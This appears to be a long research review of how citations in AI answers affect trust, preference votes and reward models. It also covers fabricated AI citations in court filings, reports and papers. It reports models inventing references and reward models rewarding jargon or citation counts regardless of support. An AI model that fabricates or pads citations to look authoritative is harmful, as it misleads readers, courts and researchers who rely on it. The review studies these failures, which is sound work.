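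These rates depend on the setting. A paid participant has less reason to open a source than a patient deciding whether to take a drug, but someone asking an idle question at home may have even less. The layout probably matters too. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites evidence that people engage more with sources when the interface shows the evidence itself, for example behind a dropdown button, than when it only links to another site.

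Interviews and observation suggest that people can value citations they don't intend to open. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser, found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy without making participants feel they needed to check them. Trusting citations without checking them can be reasonable if the writer is careful because they expect readers to check. But a language model does not necessarily write more accurately because a reader could open its citations.

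### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Ding et al. and Li and Aral measured *trust*, meaning how much people say they trust an answer. *Reliance* is whether they adopt the answer as their own, and *accuracy* is whether the answer they end up with is correct. Any of the three can change without the others. Someone may rate an answer 8 out of 10 and still follow a source that contradicts it. As with persuasive explanations, more reliance improves accuracy only when the AI is right.

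Kim and colleagues measured reliance and accuracy as well as confidence. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (they do not). For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype AI. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

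| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference | Confidence when AI was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 5.61 |

With nothing added, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, unlike the persuasive explanations that Palod and colleagues tested.

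But when Theta was wrong, sources also raised people's confidence by half a point, and people who saw sources still ended up with the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. People rated Theta's justification for its wrong answers at 3.90 out of 7 with links and 2.81 without, though the text was the same single sentence. Sources worked both as evidence and as an authority cue in this experiment. A study that measured only confidence or ratings of Theta's justifications would have missed the fall in reliance on wrong answers.

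Opening the sources seems to explain some of the benefit. When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked on a source, 24.2% if they had sources but did not click, and 19.5% if they had none. This comparison probably overstates the effect of clicking, because people who click may already be more sceptical or careful. The small advantage for people who had sources but did not click could be chance, or the links may have prompted them to think harder. Of the people who described how they decided, 45 wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when its sources contradicted it. Another 29 wrote that they had rejected its answer when it gave no sources, so they were using citations as a cue without reading any.

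Whether to show an explanation along with sources depends on how often the AI is right. At the acceptance rates in the table, people using an AI that is right half the time would answer 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with both. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would answer 69.2% correctly with sources alone and 74.2% with both. The calculation assumes that people would accept answers at the same rates from a more accurate AI, which they might not.

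### Evidence that readers can see

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people rate the accuracy of answers from three language models on a scale from 1 to 5. Some answers were correct, and others contained a minor or major error that the researchers had asked for. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question on the same page, without having to click. A third group ran their own search, starting from a query the researchers had already typed in.

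| Type of answer | No search results | Results on the page | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Seeing search results lowered people's ratings of wrong answers without lowering their ratings of correct ones. The average difference between correct answers and those with major errors grew from 0.97 to 1.34 points when results were on the page, and to 1.53 when people searched for themselves. People with search results still rated answers with minor errors above the middle of the scale on average. Only people who ran their own search rated correct answers significantly higher than the group without results did. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may discount supporting evidence when the AI itself presents it.

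About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, and they came from searching for the question. Ding and colleagues instead searched for pages relevant to the answer, which may tend to find pages that agree with it, whether or not it is right. A system that chooses its citations this way could give readers sources that repeat its mistake. Access to search results does not always help, since Nahar and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made misinformation seem more believable.

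Helping people notice errors made them like the AI less. Its overall rating fell from 3.55 out of 5 without results to 3.34 when results were on the page and 3.33 when people did their own searches. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that the extra reading may have contributed. A developer who chose features by user ratings could end up replacing useful evidence with a plain answer, or with citations that nobody opens.

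Two other experiments offer less direct evidence. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) had people choose between cars using either an ordinary search engine or a GPT-3.5 tool that gave answers without links. The groups decided about equally well when the model was right, but users of the AI tool relied too much on its answers when it was wrong. The tools differed in much more than their sources, so the result shows only that links may help prevent this overreliance. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking data that an AI had extracted from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages, and explanations by a language model. The explanations let people work quickly but made them less likely to detect errors.

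Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, came closer to a preference vote. People chose which of two answers they found more trustworthy, with and without supporting information. One answer was objectively better. The information identified the sources, showed how well the facts were grounded, or indicated how much of the topic the answer covered. It steered people toward the better answer, but their choices also depended strongly on how clear and practical the answers were and on what people already knew.

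None of these experiments gave people wrong answers with only fabricated citations and then asked them to decide what was true. Kim and colleagues expect that junk or broken links would not help and could do harm by making a response look more trustworthy. Li and Aral's results make that plausible, since a broken link did not noticeably reduce trust. But their participants did not have to make a decision, and someone who must act on an answer might be more likely to notice that a source does not exist.

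## What votes on AI answers show about citations

In the citation experiments, researchers decided which answers had citations. On public comparison sites, people ask their own questions, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These sites have collected tens of thousands of votes on answers with citations. But nobody assigns the citations at random, so researchers have to use statistics to separate their effect from the effects of answer length and model quality.

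### How votes become weights

The Bradley–Terry model, which links votes to a reward model's scores in RLHF, can also help researchers estimate how strongly a feature of an answer goes with winning. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, use a version that amounts to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the general strengths of the models that wrote the two answers, and $z$ is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, such as how many more citations. The researchers want to know the weight $\gamma$, so a computer finds the strengths and weight whose predicted probabilities best fit the actual votes. The strengths are included because some of the best models may also cite heavily, and their wins would otherwise look like evidence that voters like citations. A positive weight means that answers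 with more citations win more often than expected from their models' strengths.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two equally strong models compete 1,000 times, that A always leads by one unit of citations, and that A wins 552 times. The odds of A winning are 552 to 448, and the weight is the natural logarithm of those odds:

$$\gamma = \ln\frac{552}{448} \approx 0.209$$

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a weight of 0.209 for the number of citations when members of the public voted. They normalized the differences between answers before fitting the statistical model, so 0.209 is not the effect of one extra citation. In this kind of analysis, one unit is usually one standard deviation of the difference, and the percentages below assume that it is. An answer that leads by one standard deviation in citations would win about 55% of the time against an answer from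 an equally strong AI model. If its model would win 80% of the time anyway, the same lead raises that to only about 83%.

### Votes from the public

Before these votes, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check answers from four AI search engines for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The engines with better citations tended to get lower ratings for fluency and usefulness, perhaps because they copied closely from web pages, including parts that did not answer the question. The raters judged one answer at a time, so the study did not show how citations affect a choice between two answers.

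Search Arena opened in March 2025 as a tab on the comparison site Chatbot Arena. In seven weeks, its users cast 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models, nearly all of which could search the web. Voters saw two answers side by side, with clickable citations, and could choose either one, call a tie or reject both. The site randomly showed citations in either the model developer's own style or a standard format, and the format made no significant difference to the votes.

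Answers with more citations tended to win, as did longer answers, but neither feature guaranteed a win. Length had a larger weight (0.334) than the number of citations. Perplexity's strongest reasoning model cited fewer sources than its counterpart without reasoning, but won slightly more often (66.6% against 63.7%). With the number of citations held constant, voters tended to slightly favour answers that cited programming sites, blogs and social media, and to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia. After looking at some of the losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent events. In one case, the losing answer to a sports question cited Wikipedia and the winning one cited a news outlet with more recent information. A voter could have preferred the winning answer for its content without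 noticing the source.

Miroyan and colleagues then examined whether the sources supported the claims. They took about 100 conversations for each of eight types of request and downloaded more than 20,000 cited documents. A Gemini model split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the page it cited, and labelled the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, while contradicting ones had no significant effect. They conclude that users "do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations".

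That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. If one unit is a standard deviation, equal weights do not mean that voters gave a supporting citation and an irrelevant one equal credit, because the number of each kind may vary by different amounts from answer to answer. Answers that make more claims also tend to have more citations of both kinds, so both weights may partly reflect how much an answer covers. The label "irrelevant" is fairly loose too. When the researchers read some of the citations with that label, they found sources on a related subject and claims that went slightly beyond the source, and readers can easily miss both problems. But the result is evidence against the idea that voters reliably rejected unsupported citations, since that should have produced a negative weight.

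Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational". They describe the analyses of length and citation count separately, and use a model with all the features together to adjust the rankings of the AI systems. The weight of 0.209 for citations may therefore include some of the appeal of longer answers. If citations had no influence, but an answer one standard deviation ahead in citations was on average 0.6 standard deviations ahead in length, a model without length would still give citations a weight of about 0.6 × 0.334 (the weight for length), or 0.20, which is almost the reported figure. The true overlap may well be smaller, but it would not have to be extreme to account for much of the effect.

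### Votes from researchers

SciArena is a similar site for questions about scientific literature, and Zhao and colleagues report more than 20,000 of its votes. In its first phase, the voters were 102 PhD and other graduate students, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site finds about 30 relevant passages from papers and gives the same passages to both models. It then removes formatting such as bold text and bullet points from their answers and puts the citations in the same style.

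Zhao and colleagues fitted the same kind of model as Miroyan and colleagues. To examine how well citations supported the claims in the answers, they sampled 3,000 votes and had OpenAI's o4-mini label the citations. The table gives each weight, then the chance that an answer one unit ahead on that measure beats an answer from an equally strong model.

| The answer has more | Search Arena | SciArena |
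|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), including contradicting ones |
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

In SciArena, the number of citations hardly mattered, and answers tended to lose when their citations didn't support them. This result is not fully comparable with Search Arena's, because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category, and voters might have objected mainly to the contradictions. But in Search Arena, contradicting citations had no significant effect even when counted separately.

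The negative weight also does not prove that researchers checked the sources. An answer that misuses its sources is probably more likely to contain mistakes, and someone who knows the field can spot a mistake without opening the sources. Some voters may have noticed the misuse itself. Zhao and colleagues read 100 answers that had lost unexpectedly or that voters had rejected along with their rivals. Conflict with the cited papers was one of the five most common problems.

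Zhao and colleagues also looked at 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, then the top model on the site, and attributed its success partly to precise terminology and fuller accounts of the papers it cited. In answers to a question about how children acquire polysemy, the several meanings of a single word, Claude Opus 4 mentioned "the mean polysemy of words used by children", while o3 specified "the average number of WordNet or SemCor senses per produced token". (WordNet and SemCor are resources that list or label the meanings of words.) o3's wording tells a linguist how the original study measured polysemy, but to anyone else it is little more than a sign of expertise. Voters could therefore have preferred it because it was informative or only because it sounded expert. The study did not estimate a weight for terminology, so its influence on the votes is unknown.

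### More citations or more sources

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, by Hou and colleagues, reanalyzes the SciArena votes with more controls. It uses 12,249 votes in which one answer won and both had citations. The analysis controls for which models wrote the answers, the type and subject of the question, the length of each answer, and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. It also separates the number of citations from the diversity of their sources, which a simple count mixes together.

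Hou and colleagues measure diversity by Shannon entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that point to source $i$, the diversity is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An answer with eight citations to eight different papers scores 3. If five of the eight citations point to one paper and the rest to three others, the score is about 1.5.

The results are changes in an answer's chance of winning when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation.

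| Feature | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse sources | +1.8 | 0.1 to 3.5 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −5.3 to −1.8 |
| Older sources | +0.7 | −0.3 to 1.7 |
| Longer answer | −1.2 | −3.4 to 1.0 |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | 1.0 to 7.4 |

The researchers preferred answers with fewer citations and, by a small and barely significant margin, more diverse sources. The estimate for number of citations, −3.5 points, holds diversity constant. An answer can gain citations without gaining diversity by citing the same papers repeatedly, which readers may find tiresome. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a writer adds a new paper. If new papers raised both features by one standard deviation, the net change would be about −1.8 points. This is still negative, so the difference between citations and sources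 explains only part of the gap between these votes and Search Arena's.

Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of scholarly questions, with votes from a pool of 31 annotators with PhD-level training. The effects had the same directions but were larger, at +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number of citations, although the second estimate only just reached significance. These answers had numbered citations and a reference list, but some numbers had no entry in the list and some entries were not cited in the text. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Voters could find a mismatch by scrolling to the end of the answer, so this is evidence that they noticed careless referencing, but not that they read the sources.

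The ResearchQA results need more caution than those from SciArena. The sample is small, every comparison was between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis has no separate term for which model wrote the answer. If voters preferred one model for its accuracy, that preference could appear in the results as an effect of any habit of that model. The very large figure for length, +21.4 points, may partly reflect this.

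### Why the results conflict

Voters could open the cited sources on Search Arena and, as Hou and colleagues note, in both of their datasets, so access does not distinguish the studies. The share of voters who opened the sources may have differed, though this can't be determined from the votes. Readers in the randomized experiments usually left citations unopened, and someone with a casual question about phones has less reason to check them than a trained annotator does.

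Expertise is a more plausible explanation. A researcher who recognizes a cited paper knows roughly what it found and can tell when it is irrelevant without opening it. Researchers' votes also seem fairly consistent. A second expert agreed with the first on 82% of 400 SciArena comparisons. Experts agreed with the original voter on 68% of 100 Search Arena votes, where guessing would give 50%. The two checks followed different procedures, and only the person who asked a question knows exactly what they wanted, so the gap may be weak evidence about the voters' competence.

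But some experts seem to reward long reference lists. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a third site, confusingly called ScienceArena, where PhD students and faculty members compared research done by AI. In votes on literature reviews, its developers found that answers with more citations consistently did better, even when they discussed each source only briefly. In one case, where the losing answer had just five citations, they describe the number of citations as having "an almost decisive effect". Answers that cited fewer but more important papers and interpreted them in more depth often lost to answers with more references, although another answer did well by comparing methods in a table.

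OmniScientist interprets this as a visual bias, in which a page full of names and years looks scholarly. That is possible, but the paper supports it with examples and general observations, without giving the number of votes or adjusting for length. A literature review is supposed to cover the literature, and one with five references has probably left a lot out, so voters who marked it down for that were judging its content. The preference for many shallow references over a few well-explained ones is harder to defend, and is better evidence of bias if a proper analysis confirms it.

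Question type does not easily explain why citations mattered less in SciArena than in Search Arena. Within Search Arena, citation count had its largest effect on requests for analysis and no significant effect on requests for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. SciArena's users mostly asked for explanations of scientific concepts, the state of the art in a field, or its open problems. Many of these questions are closer to analysis than to debugging, so if question type explained the difference, citations should have mattered more in SciArena.

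SciArena and Search Arena also differ in how answers came to have more citations. In SciArena, both models worked from the same passages, so a longer list of citations reflected only how a model wrote its answer. In Search Arena, each system did its own search, and one that searched more widely could both find better information and cite more pages. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of the time when set to use a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount. The larger setting also produced longer answers with more citations, so these results cannot show whether the extra material, the length or the citations helped.

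Another test suggests that voters also value the information that search provides. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena with and without web search, and turned off citations in the version with search. The two versions did about equally well overall, but voters preferred the one with search for factual questions, even though it showed no citations. A high number of citations in Search Arena was therefore probably a somewhat reliable sign of a better answer, and voters who favoured it were not necessarily making a mistake.

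The choice of controls also matters. Votes from the same site gave a weight slightly above zero in one analysis and a clear penalty in the other. The two analyses did not use exactly the same votes, but the larger difference is that Hou and colleagues controlled for length, unique content and diversity at the same time. Nobody has published an analysis of Search Arena with the same controls. Adding them might considerably reduce the measured preference for citations, but length is unlikely to explain all of it, because the randomized experiments found that links slightly increased trust in answers.

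The cause of the preference matters less to someone training a model on votes than to a psychologist, because, as Hou and colleagues point out, an AI judge can learn to rely on a feature that does not influence people's choices. (The four AI judges they tested on the same answers had citation preferences that differed from the researchers' and from each other's.) A reward model trained on Search Arena's votes could similarly learn to favour answers with many citations, even if voters had chosen those answers for their length or better information.

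## False citations in courts, reports and research papers

People who use AI sometimes copy its citations into documents of their own, including court filings, commissioned reports and research papers.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023, Mata's lawyers answered with a filing that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) reconstructs how this happened.

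Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the filing. He had only practised in state courts, and the question involved federal bankruptcy law, which he didn't know. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing after reading it for style, without looking up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases and the few they could find didn't support the points Mata's lawyers had cited them for. The judge searched too, had the same trouble, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies.

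They produced excerpts that also came from ChatGPT. One, from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real federal judges, but its docket number and its volume and page belonged to other cases. Castel wrote that the decisions had "some traits that are superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions", but he called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The excerpt starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a complaint by another man who was bumped from an overbooked flight. Some of the cases it cited did not exist, and others existed but did not contain the words it quoted.

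Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* but could not find it. He told the court that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get, and said, "I just never thought it could be made up". His mistake was partly a misunderstanding of ChatGPT, because someone who believes it can only find cases, not invent them, will not treat a failed search as a warning.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Castel wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it. The citations helped the case of the people who accepted them, while Avianca's lawyers knew the subject and their client would gain if they found a fault.

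### Cases since then

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025. It had 99 cases when *AI 'hallucinations' are a growing problem for the legal profession* (Hiltzik, 2025) described it that May, and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The figures for recent quarters may still rise as he hears of more decisions.

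The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and some in which the court discussed unconfirmed AI use. "I can only cover cases where people got caught," Charlotin told Hiltzik. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate. A rise in cases could mean that more people are using AI carelessly, or that more judges are looking for false citations.

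The database also gives little information about which AI systems produced the errors. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in the database in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The entries for lawyers name a tool in only 117 cases, most often ChatGPT.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes an order issued on 18 May 2026 by Jerry Edwards Jr., a federal judge in Louisiana. While reviewing a motion to exclude evidence from a personal injury case, Edwards found seven quotations that either did not appear in the rulings cited or misrepresented them. The lawyer said that a law clerk had caught other false quotations in his first draft. He then asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to fix the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. Edwards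 fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

Edwards still granted part of the motion. Charlotin has seen other lawyers win despite false citations "because they were right on the merits". A false citation is therefore a reason to distrust the writer's research, but it doesn't prove that the conclusion is wrong.

Judges can also miss false citations, even in their own orders. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order had cited a non-existent appellate decision, among other errors. The judge said a law clerk had used AI and that the draft should never have gone on the court's docket.

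Courts also have to decide what counts as fabricated. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (Volokh, 2026) quotes an April 2026 ruling in which a New York magistrate judge counted cases he couldn't find by name, as well as citations that did not lead to the named case and had nothing to do with the point. He did not count real cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had completely misdescribed, although he thought those might also deserve sanctions.

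Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports how a company called LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors from American cases. Fabricated citations made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. The real share of misrepresentations may be higher, because searching for a case's name is often enough to expose an invented one, while someone has to read a real case to see that a lawyer has misused it.

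### Commissioned reports

A government that commissions a report usually has no opponent with a reason to attack the report's references. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte partially refunded the Australian government for a report with false references. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, puts the refund at 98,000 Australian dollars and also mentions American government reports that needed corrections because of fabricated citations. In his view, people in all these cases used language models and didn't check the output well enough. The refund is not evidence that any official relied on the false references or that the report's conclusions were wrong.

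### Accepted conference papers

In January 2026, GPTZero, which makes AI-detection tools, published an analysis of papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI conferences. It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them, or about 1.1% of those scanned. Its software flagged references it couldn't find, and its staff checked each one. Ansari used GPTZero's data. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can look up the references it listed.

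Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Ansari argues that they missed the false references because each combined several plausible features, such as familiar names and suitable technical terms. Some were hard to spot. One had a valid identifier that opened a real paper with a different title and authors. But another listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and a third listed "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a note that its web address was still "to be updated".

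A reviewer who read "Firstname Lastname" would almost certainly have noticed it. Reviewers more likely skipped these entries, much as participants in the citation experiments seldom opened sources. A reviewer who missed a false reference was not necessarily persuaded by it, and might have accepted the paper just as readily without it. Nobody recorded what the reviewers looked at, so Ansari's explanation remains a guess.

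False references can also spread from paper to paper. One of the 100 had appeared in an early version of another paper and was corrected in a later version. Ansari thinks a language model learned it from the early version, though a person could also have copied it.

### How common false references are in research

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched two large databases for each title, used a language model to clean up the titles that failed and remove non-academic sources, and then tried Google Scholar. Some real references fail every search because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured the failure rate from before language models were widely used and counted only the rise above it as hallucinated. This method estimates how many references in a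 whole collection are hallucinated, but it doesn't identify which ones.

| Collection | Estimated hallucinated references, August 2025 | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computing preprints) | 0.39% | 256 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 476 |
| SSRN (social science and law working papers) | 1.91% | 52 |
| PubMed Central (published papers) | 0.27% | 370 |

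If the trend continued to the end of 2025, these collections gained about 147,000 hallucinated references that year. Most were scattered among papers whose other references could be matched. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more hallucinated references, which supports the idea that language models caused much of the rise. Moderators on arXiv, who do not systematically check reference lists, let through an estimated 78.8%.

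An audit published in The Lancet found far fewer fabricated references in the same archive. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* summarises the results. Maxim Topaz and his team checked 97.1 million references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found that 4,046 were fabricated. By the end of 2025, the rate was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The papers that Zhao, Wang and colleagues sampled from PubMed Central had about 51 references each, so their 0.27% implies roughly 1,390 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many.

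Differences in method probably account for much of this gap. Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). A fabricated reference may well lack one. The excess that Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured could also include new kinds of ordinary error. Both audits, however, found a steep rise from mid-2024. In the Lancet audit, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz's team suspects language models but does not rule out other causes, such as paper mills, which produce fake research for sale.

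Topaz began the work after an AI app he was using to polish a paper added a false reference. Several reviewers missed it before an editor caught it, and he was "mortified", he told CBS News for *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

Smaller audits also found increases, although they define false references differently. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found references to non-existent work in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) used automated checks to find 464 suspect references in computing education research, but manual checks showed that only 30, in 14 papers, were clearly fabricated. Its definition of fabrication included real titles with entirely wrong authors, whereas Zhao, Wang and colleagues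 counted only non-existent titles.

### How often AI systems invent sources

Invented references are much less common in published papers than in the output of language models, probably because authors take only some of their references from AI and remove some of the false ones. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models, many of them small and cheap, for references on engineering, climate, biomedicine and AI. The models had no web search. Naser checked the title, authors and year of each reference against three databases.

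| Model | References classed as fabricated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% |

These rates are probably a little too high, because another model searched the web for 75 of the references Naser had classed as fabricated and found that eight were real. Newer models were not always better, since Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5. Every model invented more references when he asked for recent work than when he asked for foundational work, which would have come up more often in its training text.

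Naser put the same topics to the models without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. These models, at least, were not adding false references unprompted to make their answers look more credible. Charlotin's explanation for invented legal citations is simpler. Legal citations always have the same format, so a model can easily follow the pattern without a real case behind it. The court records and audits don't show that anyone trained these models to deceive.

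The newest models seem to have largely stopped inventing references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by Nature, of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The most recent ones almost never cited academic sources that don't exist. The researchers published this in a blog post without peer review, so it needs confirmation, but it fits the falling number of court cases. Topaz cautioned that people still use older models, so false references could keep entering the literature for some time.

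### Real sources that do not support the claim

A system that searches the web can cite real pages that don't support what it writes. The evidence on this is older, including a 2023 test by Liu, Zhang and Liang in which about a quarter of citations were unsupported. In a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. That range covers hallucinations in general, not just unsupported citations.

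*Musk’s Grok 3 ‘94% Inaccurate’* (eWeek, 2025) reports on a Tow Center for Digital Journalism test of how well eight AI search tools cited news articles. Overall, more than 60% of responses had incorrect or misleading citations, with rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. These errors included invented links, wrong publishers, and links to syndicated copies of the right article. A syndicated copy may still support the claim, so the figures don't show how many citations were fabricated or unsupported.

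A reference in a published paper is still strong evidence that the source exists, since about 98% of references are real even on SSRN. In Naser's test, between 43% and 89% of references from models without search were real. But none of these audits compared correct answers with incorrect ones, so they cannot show whether an answer with a citation is more likely to be correct.

As fabricated citations become rarer, searching for a source by name will become a less useful test. Suppose an older system gives 100 citations, of which 30 are fabricated, 20 are real but don't support the claim, and 50 are good. Searching for the sources removes the 30 fabricated ones, and 71% of the remaining citations are good. If a newer system gives 100 citations and fabricates none, but 20 still don't support the claim, the same search removes nothing and 80% are good. Avianca's lawyers could question most of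 the cases cited for Mata because they couldn't find them, but they had to know what the few real cases said to object to those.

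## Tests of reward models and AI judges

Developers often use models instead of people to judge answers. A reward model learns from people's preference votes, so it could copy their bias toward authority cues, exaggerate it or fail to learn it. An AI judge can work without being trained on such votes, but it has learned from much text in which technical terms and references accompany real knowledge.

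Researchers can test either kind of model with *counterfactual* pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature. This works better with models than with people, because a person remembers the first version when reading the second, while a reward model scores each version separately.

### Jargon in otherwise similar answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method on four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. They had GPT-4o write a jargon-laden and a plain version of an answer to each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. Three people compared each pair, and the researchers took the majority's choice.

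*Skew* is the percentage of pairs in which an evaluator prefers the version with the added feature, here jargon. *Miscalibration* is the percentage of pairs in which a model and the majority of people make different choices. If $m_i$ is 1 when the model prefers the jargon version of pair $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $h_i$ records the majority's choice in the same way, then over $N$ pairs

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

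A model can match people on skew and still disagree with them often. If people prefer jargon in 20 pairs out of 100 and a model prefers it in a different 20, both have a skew of 20%, but they disagree on 40 pairs.

People preferred the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models preferred it in 47.5%. The reward models therefore had no overall preference for jargon, but they chose it more than twice as often as people did. Their miscalibration was over 50%, which is about as bad as guessing. A model that picked the jargon version at random in 47.5% of pairs would disagree with the majority on

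$$0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209 \approx 49\%$$

of them. On these pairs, a reward model's choice said almost nothing about which version people liked better.

People also disagreed with one another. The reported agreement rate was 77.3%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so all three people agreed on about a third of the pairs. Still, only about 23% of individual votes went against the majority, a far lower rate than for the reward models' choices.

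Unlike Cruz and Lombrozo's participants, the people in this test saw both versions side by side, and they usually chose the plain one. This fits the earlier results, since jargon had helped only circular explanations and GPT-4o's answers were probably fairly complete.

Miscalibration in this test means disagreement with ordinary readers, which is not necessarily a mistake about quality. GPT-4o wrote the jargon versions for technically proficient readers and the plain ones for non-experts, and the researchers recruited voters online without selecting for subject knowledge. Specialists might have chosen differently, as the researchers voting on SciArena perhaps did when they favoured o3's precise terms.

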